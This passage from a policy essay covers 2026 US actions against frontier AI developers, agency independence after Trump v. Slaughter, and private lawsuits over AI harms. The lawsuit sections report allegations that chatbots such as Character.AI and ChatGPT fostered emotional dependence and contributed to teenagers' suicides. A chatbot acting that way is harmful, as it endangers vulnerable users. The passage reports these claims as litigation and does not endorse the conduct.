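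Security concerns best explain the timing. Work on the June order followed the announcement of Mythos, and Anthropic says it worked with the government on its approach for about ten weeks. The October actions followed the disclosures about hacked websites. Former Biden adviser Saif Khan also blamed the administration's earlier dismissal of AI risks. He told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that the administration had not hired the experts it needed and ended up with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. If he is right, neglect in 2025 contributed to overreach in 2026, because officials had no tested procedures and could take only blunt measures when they became worried.

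Security does not easily explain why Commerce singled out Anthropic's models on June 12. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If those abilities were the problem, removing one company's models would do little to keep such abilities from foreign spies.

Hostility towards Anthropic is another possible explanation. The company had been at odds with the Pentagon since at least February, after seeking limits on military use of its models. The administration tried to label it a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is fighting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials, and saw the order as another use of the law against a company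 they disliked.

The treatment of OpenAI weakens that explanation. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) wrote that the main question after June 12 was whether Anthropic was a special case, and that the limits on GPT-5.6 answered it. The FTC then sent its October demands to both companies. Even Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it.

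Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch and kept some customers throughout, while Anthropic received a binding order after its launch and lost all of its customers. The difference may reflect the feud. It may also have arisen because Fable 5 was already public when officials learned of the bypass, and because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and had good reason to cooperate early.

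Changes among the president's advisers probably mattered too. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who had shaped the hands-off policy, were leaving or stepping back. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not oversee AI testing, but Amazon's warning went to him, and he had persuaded the White House chief of staff to take seriously the risk that Mythos posed to banks. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour, and the letter to Anthropic restored his standing. Personal ambition may therefore have played a part, but Sacks defended the export controls, so one faction did not simply defeat another.

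The case that public opinion drove these actions is weaker. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC's demands came amid growing public concern about frontier models. They also came less than three weeks before the midterm elections, and a wish to look tough on AI companies may have influenced the October actions. But the June order came three days after Fable 5 launched, when most voters had never heard of it, and followed a private warning from Amazon.

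These explanations can all be partly true. Incidents gave officials a reason to act, while personnel and old quarrels may have influenced whom they acted against and how harshly. Rules that protect enforcers only from election results would have done little to limit these influences. A published standard for restricting a model, with a deadline for giving the company the evidence, would have constrained officials whatever their motives.

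### Political money on several sides

AI companies and their leaders became major political donors during the same period. Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, spent more than $250 million in 2024 to help elect Trump and other Republicans, according to Federal Election Commission filings. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director who co-founded the AI company Inflection, gave more than $10 million to Democratic causes. After Trump won, Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, donated to his inauguration.

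Donors then began to spend on AI policy itself. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light national rules in place of differing state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, according to its filing for the second half of 2025. Meta has funded its own committees to influence state elections.

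On the other side of the debate, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour stronger AI safeguards. Adding these sums would be misleading, because some are donations recorded in official filings and others are commitments or figures from the donors' own announcements.

No study appears to have linked any of this spending to a federal enforcement decision about AI, and Public Citizen's list of dropped technology cases cannot establish such a link.

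The two companies at the centre of the 2026 events do not make a useful test of whether money buys leniency either. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the largest donors to Trump's super PAC, and the company got gentler treatment in June. Anthropic funded the other side of the AI debate and lost access to its own products for 18 days. Donations could explain the difference, but so could Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon and the timing of Amazon's report. Brockman's donation also did not spare OpenAI a restricted launch or a demand from the FTC. Leading the Future and Public First Action spend mainly on legislative elections, and a single statute could matter more to the industry than leniency in any one case.

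## Independent agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of advanced AI models. Congress had used independent agencies for more than a century to limit White House influence over decisions about particular companies. In June 2026, those agencies lost the main legal protection that had made them independent.

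### How the design was meant to work

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railroads and borrowed much of its design for the FTC in 1914. Supporters wanted the FTC to follow "a continuous policy" whoever was president.

For-cause removal protection stopped a president from firing commissioners because he disagreed with them. Staggered terms meant he inherited most of his predecessor's commissioners. On a commission with five seats and seven-year terms, about three terms end in any four years, so a president who waited for them to end would need most of his own four-year term to choose a majority, though resignations usually made this faster. Limits on party membership prevented him from filling every seat from his own party.

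Some agencies also have funding that Congress does not vote on each year. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, combines such funding with the longest terms. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so only about two of them expire during a president's four-year term.

Few agencies have all of these features. In *Deconstructing Independent Agencies* (2013), Datla and Revesz compared agencies on seven of them, including removal protection, fixed terms and the power to go to court without the Justice Department. They found no feature shared by all the supposedly independent agencies and concluded that agencies lie along a continuum. In *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015), Selin used 50 structural features of 321 agencies to measure independence on two scales, one for limits on who can run the agency and one for limits on political review of its policies. An agency can therefore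 have well-protected leaders and still need White House approval for its rules.

President Trump began by targeting the second kind of independence. In February 2025, Executive Order 14215 required most independent agencies to submit significant rules to the White House for review and to consult it on their priorities. It also barred their staff from advancing a legal interpretation that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. A month later, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners.

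### The end of Humphrey's Executor

Franklin Roosevelt also fired an FTC commissioner, in 1933. William Humphrey was a conservative who had called the agency an instrument of oppression. He died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his pay. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), on the theory that the FTC exercised no executive power and only assisted Congress and the courts.

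Rebecca Slaughter, one of the commissioners Trump fired, relied on that precedent. Trump had first nominated her in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

Chief Justice Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that a president needs subordinates to enforce the laws and can answer for their conduct only if he can remove them. The Constitution mentions removing officers only by impeachment, so Roberts inferred the president's removal power from the single presidency and from the debates of 1789, when the First Congress created the first departments and treated the power to remove their heads as already belonging to the president. The Court had relied on the same debates in *Myers v. United States* (1926), which upheld the firing of a postmaster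 without the Senate's consent.

*Humphrey's Executor* had avoided *Myers* only by describing the FTC as non-executive. Roberts called that description "almost fictional" and pointed to later decisions that had classed the FTC's main powers as executive: writing rules that bind companies, deciding cases inside the agency, and suing in federal court. Because the FTC has these powers, the president must be able to fire its members at will. The majority overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

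Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that the Constitution leaves the matter to Congress, which creates the offices. Parliament had often limited the English king's power to dismiss officials, and Alexander Hamilton had told voters in 1788 that removing an official would require the Senate's consent. On her reading, Congress in 1789 decided only that the president could remove department heads without the Senate, and did not consider whether a statute could limit his reasons. She also objected that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for 90 years when it created dozens of agencies.

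The dissent is stronger on the history of removal than on the nature of the FTC's work. The debates of 1789 concerned departments run by one secretary, so they are uncertain evidence about commissions. But the FTC was plainly enforcing the law when it won a $2.5 billion judgment from Amazon in 2025.

### The Federal Reserve and a future AI commission

On the same day, Roberts wrote for a different majority in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The justices voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues, because Trump had not given her notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. The majority also said a valid cause must meet a substantial threshold, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the job.

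The majority upheld the governors' protection by comparing the Federal Reserve with the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816. Private shareholders chose most of those banks' directors, which kept politicians from manipulating the currency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Barrett, who had joined the *Slaughter* majority, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. It describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far and suggests that the justices may look for similar founding-era precedents when they consider other agencies.

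An AI commission would have trouble finding one. Congress also could not safely rely on the Federal Reserve's exception by placing an AI regulator inside the Fed, because the justices tied that exception to monetary policy.

Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. That would seem to include licensing a frontier model, ordering a developer to withdraw one, and fining a developer for a false safety report. The commission that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted could still exist, with several members and fixed terms, but the president could fire any member who refused to approve a friendly company's model. Gibson Dunn expects policy to become more volatile from one administration to the next (*Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026).

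Party limits also become much weaker. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that a president can now fire the other party's commissioners and leave their seats empty, as Trump has done at the FTC. A president who wants a full commission could also choose independents or members of the other party who agree with him.

The ruling may also affect the people who do the daily work of enforcement. The majority did not decide whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers from being fired, and the Congressional Research Service says the ruling could affect the civil service and the judges who hear cases inside agencies. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar quoted by the ABA Journal, thought the opinion's language could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees. The administration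 has also used a separate exception in civil service law to reclassify tens of thousands of policy-related jobs, making the people in them easier to fire.

### Did independence steady enforcement?

Enforcement at independent agencies changed with elections long before *Slaughter*. A new president could already name a new chair at once. Wood and Waterman found that seven agencies, including the FTC and other independent commissions, responded to the change from Carter to Reagan. Sotomayor herself wrote that nobody could seriously doubt that the FTC's priorities shifted between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations.

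The SEC and the EPA offer a rough comparison between a commission and an agency run by one official whom the president can fire. Both brought cases at fairly similar rates under the first Trump administration and under Biden, and both brought far fewer after January 2025. This suggests that the legal form made little difference, but the agencies do different work, and the president was already firing commissioners at other agencies when the SEC's case count fell. The SEC is also an imperfect test because its statute never protected its commissioners from removal. Gorsuch noted in his *Slaughter* concurrence that people had treated them as if it did.

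Independence probably slowed changes of direction more than it prevented them. It also kept members of the other party inside the agency, where they could read confidential files, question staff and publish dissents. A minority-party commissioner could not stop the majority from dropping a case against the president's friend, but she could make dropping it embarrassing. The two Republicans who set aside the Rytr order had no Democratic colleague to write a dissent.

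### The democratic case against insulation

Beyond the technical constitutional argument, supporters of presidential control argue that voters can punish bad enforcement only if they know who is responsible. When commissioners are protected from removal, the president can blame commissioners he did not choose, and the commissioners never face an election. Roberts repeated Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

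Insulating agencies from presidential control can also frustrate a legitimate election result. If a candidate promises lighter AI regulation and wins, those who voted for it have a fair claim to see the promise carried out. The FTC approved the Rytr order after Trump had won the 2024 election. AI enforcement decisions involve values as well as expertise, because officials must weigh a possible harm against the possible loss of a useful product, and scientists have no special authority to make that choice for everyone else.

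Agencies independent of the president are still subject to politics. Roberts quoted Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters, who wrote as a professor in 2001 that insulating agencies from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over them. The FTC's history supports her, since the commission had to retreat when the membership of one Senate subcommittee changed in the late 1970s. Voters in only a few states had chosen those senators, whereas the whole country votes for president.

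James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, told NPR that he did not think agencies had ever been independent, because everything must belong to one of the three branches. On this view, protecting commissioners only hides who controls them. It can also shield officials who overreach and career staff whose politics differ from the public's.

These are good reasons to let an election change an agency's priorities, but weaker reasons to let the president control individual cases. A voter may want fewer AI cases without wanting the president to choose which companies escape them. The public also cannot hold anyone responsible for a case that an agency closes in private, and a president in a second term cannot run again.

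Sotomayor argued that accountability competes with other constitutional values, including continuity and impartial administration. The old design still gave the president considerable influence, since he named the chair, shaped the agency's budget and could remove a commissioner for real neglect. But the more influence presidents had over protected commissions, the less those protections could steady enforcement.

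*A President Unbound*, an article in the California Law Review, recalls that Chief Justice Rehnquist, a conservative, took the other side in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). He endorsed the concern that the "coercive influence" of a power to fire FTC commissioners at will would threaten the commission's independence. A president with that power may be able to sway commissioners without firing any of them.

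Justice Gorsuch joined the *Slaughter* majority but shared part of this worry. Congress had given these agencies broad powers to make rules and decide disputes, perhaps because it expected them to be independent, and the president now controls those powers. A company that survives an investigation by one agency could face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution from a third, all coordinated by the White House. Gorsuch wants courts to return much of this power to Congress and judges. That would reduce the danger of overreach but do little for people harmed when an agency stops enforcing a law.

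### Votes, quorums and confirmations

Congress can no longer protect an FTC commissioner's job, but it can still regulate how a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service says the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and it mentions quorum and supermajority requirements as possible responses to *Slaughter*. A quorum rule sets how many members must take part in a decision. A supermajority rule could require four votes out of five, so the president's party would need a vote from a commissioner outside the party.

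The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has worked this way since the 1970s. It has six seats, no more than three for either party, and needs four votes to open an investigation. In *Dysfunction and Deadlock* (2017), the Democratic commissioner Ann Ravel calculated that commissioners had deadlocked on about 3 percent of substantive votes in enforcement cases closed in 2006, and on 30 percent in 2016. Ravel was a party to these disputes, and commissioners may have honest legal reasons to vote no, but a tie has the same effect as a decision not to enforce.

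Following *Heckler v. Chaney*, a federal appeals court held in 2018 that judges could not review a deadlocked FEC dismissal if the commissioners who blocked the case had relied on prosecutorial discretion. The FEC also cannot open an investigation without a quorum, which it lost in spring 2025 after the president removed one commissioner and others left.

Supermajority rules therefore protect companies from overreach much better than they protect the public from neglect, though the effect depends on which decision needs the extra vote.

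| Rule for a commission split 3–2 | Can the majority party bring a case alone? | Can the majority party block a case alone? | Can the minority party block a case alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes to bring a case | Yes | Yes | No |
| Four votes to bring a case | No | Yes | Yes |
| Four votes to reject a case that staff recommend | Yes, if staff recommend it | No | No |

The last rule would guard against neglect, but it would also let weak cases through more often. Congress could apply the same idea to final orders. If cancelling an order had required four votes, the two remaining FTC commissioners could not have set aside the one against Rytr, even if they were right that the original commission had misread the law.

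A determined president could still get around such a rule. The chair could appoint a bureau director who recommends few cases, or the president could fire the commissioners who refuse to reject one. Firing people works against him if it leaves too few votes to do what he wants, but a president who wants an agency to do nothing may be happy to see it paralysed, and a quorum rule can help him paralyse it. The FTC's own rules let a majority of the commissioners in office act, which is why two people can run it. A statutory quorum of four would have stopped them from cancelling the Rytr order and from investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

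The Senate can use confirmation as leverage, especially when an agency needs the president's nominees to reach a quorum. Senators could refuse to confirm a president's allies until he also nominated people from the other party. But he could fire those people the day after the vote, so this bargain is much less reliable than it was when Slaughter joined the FTC. Long refusals also leave posts empty, which reduces enforcement.

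Congress could also take powers away from an agency it no longer trusts, but this can be hard to do. Gorsuch described the difficulty as a ratchet. A simple majority in each house and the president's signature are enough to delegate a power, but taking it back may require two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. An AI statute can reduce this problem by giving the agency narrow powers at the start, or powers that expire unless Congress renews them. However, opponents of enforcement would only have to block a renewal to end an expiring power.

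### What separate funding did for the CFPB

*Insulating Agencies* (Barkow 2010) argued that removal protection was only one defence against industry influence, and that funding, ties to state enforcers and the ability to publish persuasive information also mattered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a hard test of the claim about funding. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis to protect customers of financial firms. The Federal Reserve funds it, up to a legal cap, so hostile legislators cannot defund it through the annual budget. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024.

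The Court had already ended the CFPB director's removal protection in 2020. In February 2025, President Trump fired the director, Rohit Chopra, and soon put Russell Vought, the White House budget chief, in charge. Vought told staff to stop work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it already had about $711 million. The bureau dropped suits against Capital One and the operator of the payment service Zelle, and in April its leaders tried to lay off almost 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees.

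The funding system made this easier because Congress had protected the CFPB's money from legislators but left the director in control of it. The director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs and requests that amount from the Federal Reserve, so a director who wants to shrink the bureau can request nothing.

Courts did more than the funding rule to keep the CFPB open. A federal judge blocked the mass dismissals, and the case moved back and forth through the appeals court. In November 2025 the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve could not lawfully pay the CFPB while the Fed was running losses. The judge rejected that argument in December, and Vought requested $145 million the next month. These rulings kept the bureau open but could not make it investigate anyone. Its funding was also not fully protected from Congress, which had cut the cap almost in half in July 2025.

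An AI agency would be somewhat safer if it received a fixed sum each year without its head having to request it. Its leaders could still leave the money unspent or spend it on something other than enforcement. Separate funding works best when the agency's leaders want to do the job and outsiders want to stop them.

### Bodies that investigate but cannot punish

*Slaughter* left more room for independence at agencies that only gather and publish information. Roberts cited an earlier decision that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress. He added that Congress may establish independent agencies to help with its own functions. Gibson Dunn reads the opinion as leaving open whether the president can fire the heads of agencies in the legislative branch.

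The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the best-known investigator of this kind, though it is not in the legislative branch. It investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot fine an airline or write a safety rule, so companies and regulators have less reason to fight its findings. The board publishes its recommendations, so the public can see what a regulator has ignored.

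A similar body for AI could investigate serious incidents and test disputed models. In the dispute over Fable 5, a neutral report could have shown whether the Commerce Department had overreacted or Anthropic had played down a real threat. State enforcers and private plaintiffs could also have learned from the report what happened, without waiting for the FTC.

The law on such a body is unsettled. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, and a court might treat forcing a private company to hand over a model as an exercise of executive power. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which also investigates accidents without issuing fines, among the agencies that the president will now probably control. Trump had already fired the NTSB's vice chair in May 2025. A body inside the legislative branch would be safer from the president, but Congress could cut its budget or pressure its staff, and the justices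 have not allowed officials who answer to Congress to enforce the law.

Congress would also have to decide how others could use the AI investigators' reports. Federal law bars NTSB reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages, partly so that investigators can find causes without deciding who should pay. If an AI statute copied that rule, developers might cooperate more readily, but an injured person would have to prove again in court what the investigators had already established.

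## Private lawsuits

A private right of action lets customers sue a company without any official's approval. A new administration cannot withdraw their suit, though a president can fire an FTC commissioner who votes to sue the company. A legislature can repeal the right and courts can narrow it, but both have to act in public.

### Four kinds of private suit

A statute that creates a private right of action usually specifies who may sue, what they can win and who pays the lawyers. The fee rule often determines whether anyone sues, because American litigants normally pay their own lawyers and few people would spend $20,000 to recover $1,000. Many statutes therefore require a losing company to pay the plaintiff's legal fees but don't require a losing plaintiff to pay the company's.

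Suppose 1,000 people each have a claim worth $1,000, and a class action costs $500,000. If they pay their own costs, they need at least a 50 percent chance of winning for the case to be worth bringing. If the company must pay those costs when it loses, a 33 percent chance is enough. One person spending $20,000 on a single $1,000 claim would need a 95 percent chance even with the fee rule, so small claims depend heavily on class actions.

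| Kind of suit | Who may sue | What a winner gets | Can the government stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages suit under a statute | People the violation affected | Compensation or a fixed sum, often with legal fees | No |
| Environmental citizen suit | Anyone the violation adversely affects | A court order, fines paid to the Treasury, legal fees | Yes, by diligently prosecuting the violator itself |
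| False Claims Act suit | Someone who knows of fraud against the government | 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered | Yes, it can take over, settle or dismiss the case |
| Negligence or product liability | The injured person or their family | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages | No |

Citizen suits date from the environmental laws of the early 1970s. Under the Clean Water Act, a plaintiff must give the EPA, the state and the polluter 60 days' notice, and cannot sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the polluter in court. An agency friendly to the polluter can abuse this rule. When Friends of the Earth gave notice to Laidlaw, a waste company in South Carolina, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it first. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the state settled for $100,000 just before the notice period ran out. A federal judge let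 Friends of the Earth sue anyway because the state had not prosecuted diligently.

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to get help catching suppliers who cheated the Union Army. The Act offers little protection against an enforcement swing, because the Justice Department can dismiss a whistleblower's case over her objection. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 that judges should rarely block these dismissals. The Act also covers only fraud involving federal money, so it could apply to a developer that lied about its safety tests to win a government contract, but not to one that lied only to the public.

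Negligence and product liability law comes mostly from state court decisions, so it does not depend on an AI statute. In a negligence suit, the plaintiff must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must prove that the product was defective but need not prove that anyone was careless.

### Why Congress turns to private plaintiffs

Farhang's *The Litigation State* reports that private plaintiffs brought 97 percent of the 1.65 million lawsuits that enforced federal law over one decade. The figure overstates their share of total enforcement, since agencies handle many cases without going to court and one government suit can matter more than many private ones. But it shows how much of American regulation already works without an official deciding to sue.

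Farhang, a political scientist, argues that Congress encourages these suits partly to overcome presidents' opposition to a law. This resembles Moe's argument that a coalition will give courts a larger role if it expects to lose control of the agency. Farhang's *Public Regulation and Private Lawsuits in the American Separation of Powers System* (2008) tests the idea with the first statistical model of when Congress encourages private lawsuits, using data from 1887 to 2004. A later article (Farhang 2012) found supporting evidence in the history of labour, civil rights and environmental law.

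The Civil Rights Act of 1991 is a good example. A Democratic Congress wanted to let victims of deliberate job discrimination win larger damages. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, vetoed its first bill but signed a second that capped damages for emotional harm and punishment at $300,000 for the largest employers. Conflict with the president gave Congress a reason to rely on private suits, but his veto let him limit what plaintiffs could win.

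That kind of conflict has become more common. Farhang (2021) reports that different parties controlled Congress and the presidency 20 percent of the time between 1900 and 1968, and 69 percent from Nixon through Trump's first term. Divided control is about to return because Democrats won back Congress in November 2026. If Farhang is right, they will want any AI law they expect Trump's appointees to enforce weakly to allow private suits.

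Laws that allow private lawsuits might find some Republican support. *A New (Republican) Litigation State?* (Burbank and Farhang, 2021) examines bills introduced between 1989 and 2018 that combined a private right of action with fee rules favouring plaintiffs. Democrats had long supported such bills far more often than Republicans, but by 2015–18 the two parties supported them at roughly equal rates.

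Relying on courts also seems to make Congress write clearer laws. *Legislating for Litigation*, a study of major regulatory statutes passed between 1947 and 2008, found about twice as much detail in the parts that relied heavily on civil suits. Congress was also more likely to give an agency power to make rules for those parts. Congress can therefore create a private right of action without leaving technical questions about AI models entirely to judges, but if an agency makes the rules, a hostile one could weaken what plaintiffs enforce.

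### Do private suits replace missing enforcement?

Farhang's research explains why Congress creates private rights of action, but it does not show that people sue more when an agency sues less. Little evidence exists on that question. Engstrom (2016), who examined about 6,000 False Claims Act suits, noted that legal scholars had produced no sustained analysis of how private enforcement changes over the life of a regulatory scheme.

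In the clearest historical example, the Natural Resources Defense Council and allied groups began bringing many Clean Water Act suits in the early 1980s, as EPA enforcement fell under Anne Gorsuch. Such suits had been rare in the previous decade. The groups could bring them because the Act requires factories to measure their own discharges and file the results publicly. They searched these reports for illegal pollution and used them as evidence in court. Outsiders have no similar records to search when an AI developer keeps its test results private.

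Biometric privacy allows a rougher comparison between states. Illinois and Texas both passed laws in the late 2000s that restrict how companies collect fingerprints and face scans. Texas left enforcement to its attorney general, who brought no case under its law for almost 13 years. Republicans held the office throughout, so a change of party cannot explain the delay or the 2022 suit against Meta that ended it. Illinois let individuals sue, and three people brought class actions against Meta, then called Facebook, in 2015.

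A private right to sue does not guarantee quick enforcement. Even the Illinois law went almost unused for seven years. Private plaintiffs in Illinois still acted much sooner than the public enforcer in Texas, but the Texas suit settled for $1.4 billion, more than twice the $650 million that Facebook paid in Illinois.

### What happened in Illinois

The Illinois law, passed in 2008, requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's biometric data. A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that plaintiffs need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. Suits multiplied, reaching a total of roughly 2,000 by 2023, many of them against employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint.

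Some of the suits changed how AI companies behave. The facial recognition company Clearview AI had copied billions of photographs from the internet. To settle a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses nationwide. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021, months after a judge approved its Illinois settlement. The company cited wider social concerns and unclear regulation, so the lawsuit was probably only part of the reason.

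The law also exposed companies to damages out of proportion to any harm. The burger chain White Castle made workers scan a finger to see their pay records. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation, and White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The court suggested that the legislature fix the problem, and in August 2024 Illinois amended the law so that each person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same company. Under that rule, at $1,000 each, White Castle's workers could win about $9.5 million, close to the $9.4 million the company settled for.

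The amendment kept the private right to sue but reduced damages that the legislature had decided were excessive. It took 18 months, and companies that settled in the meantime did so under the threat of the higher damages.

### Two models for AI statutes

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, takes a similar approach to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must publish a protocol for handling conversations about suicide. They must also tell users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

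The words "per violation" in SB 243 could cause the same trouble as in Illinois. If an app failed to give each of a million children one reminder, the fixed damages might reach $1 billion. If each child missed 30 reminders and a court counted each one separately, the total would be $30 billion. But the law requires an "injury in fact", so most of those children would probably have no claim. California could remove much of the remaining uncertainty by stating whether repeated failures count as one violation or many.

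SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act instead rely mainly on the state to enforce their safety and reporting duties, though SB 53 does let employees sue over retaliation for raising safety concerns. This is partly because a developer that fails to report a dangerous incident may not have injured anyone yet, whereas a chatbot that encourages self-harm has an identifiable victim. But if the state is reluctant to enforce SB 53, most violations can go without any legal response.

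### The chatbot death cases

Families began suing chatbot companies before California had a chatbot law. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design.

Garcia settled in January 2026 with the company, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit but gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlements spared the families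 a trial, but they also meant that no appeals court reviewed the ruling on whether the app was a product and no jury heard what the companies had known.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They make seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI*, including negligence, wrongful death and strict liability for defective design. In February 2026, a judge joined the case with 11 similar suits and paused them all until the court system assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

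The parties still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. The families answer that OpenAI's deliberate design choices put emotional intimacy ahead of safety and are defects like any other. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still claim negligence, but they will have to prove that the company was careless. OpenAI can also contest the link between its conduct and the harm. In a separate suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

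A safety statute can help plaintiffs even in these ordinary injury cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the eight suits described in the plaintiffs' request to combine them use a theory called negligence per se. In California, this theory lets a court presume carelessness if a defendant broke a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Future plaintiffs could try to use SB 243's rules in the same way.

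Private plaintiffs sued before most public enforcers acted. Garcia sued eleven months before the FTC ordered companies to answer questions about companion chatbots, and the Raines sued only weeks before the order. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October. The families' suits may have drawn officials' attention to the problem, but the dates alone cannot prove it. Garcia sued while Biden was still president, so her case was not a response to lighter enforcement under Trump.

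However, the 33 suits could fail together, because one judge will decide the main legal question for all of them. A loss on appeal could also weaken similar claims throughout California. Suits in other states' courts, under those states' own laws, reduce this risk.

### Getting into court

Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other criminals, but had sent that information to businesses for only 1,853 of them. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the others could not recover damages for the false label in their files, even though Congress had given consumers a right to sue. A class action filed against OpenAI in federal court in October 2026, over its collection of children's data, may face the same problem if the children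 cannot show a concrete injury.

State courts do not have to follow this rule, which is one reason the Illinois law worked. A state could let people sue in its courts over an AI company's broken promise or missing report without proof of injury. *TransUnion* would not block these suits, though federal law may still preempt them.

*TransUnion* also supports a newer constitutional argument against federal private rights of action. The Court warned that letting Congress authorise unharmed plaintiffs to sue would intrude on the president's power to enforce the law. *Private Enforcement at the Founding and Article II*, an article in the California Law Review, describes scholars and judges who now argue that private enforcement of public laws may unconstitutionally transfer that power. *Slaughter* could encourage them, because it treats enforcing a congressional mandate as an executive function.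 Citizen suits and whistleblower suits are most at risk. A family's suit for compensation for a death is less at risk because the family is enforcing its own rights, which courts have always allowed.

Arbitration clauses keep many other claims out of court. Companies put them in their terms of service, often with a ban on class actions, so customers must bring their disputes one at a time before a private arbitrator. The Supreme Court has held that federal arbitration law overrides state rules against such bans. Without class actions, there could be nobody willing to sue over a $1,000 claim under SB 243. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included both an arbitration clause and a class action ban.

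Arbitration clauses don't block every lawsuit. A shooting victim or a hacked business may never have accepted the chatbot's terms, and a child who did can often cancel the contract. A federal judge in California refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Congress could end forced arbitration of AI claims, as it did for sexual harassment and assault claims in 2022.

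Plaintiffs who reach court still need evidence. They can demand documents and question executives, but usually only after a judge decides that their complaint contains enough facts to proceed. *The Beleaguered Sovereign* (2025) lists this pleading standard, which the Supreme Court has raised, among the barriers that now impede private enforcers. The Raines had their son's conversations, but people outside a developer have no comparable records of a model it has never released, unless an employee or a public report reveals them.

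### The suit to stop frontier development

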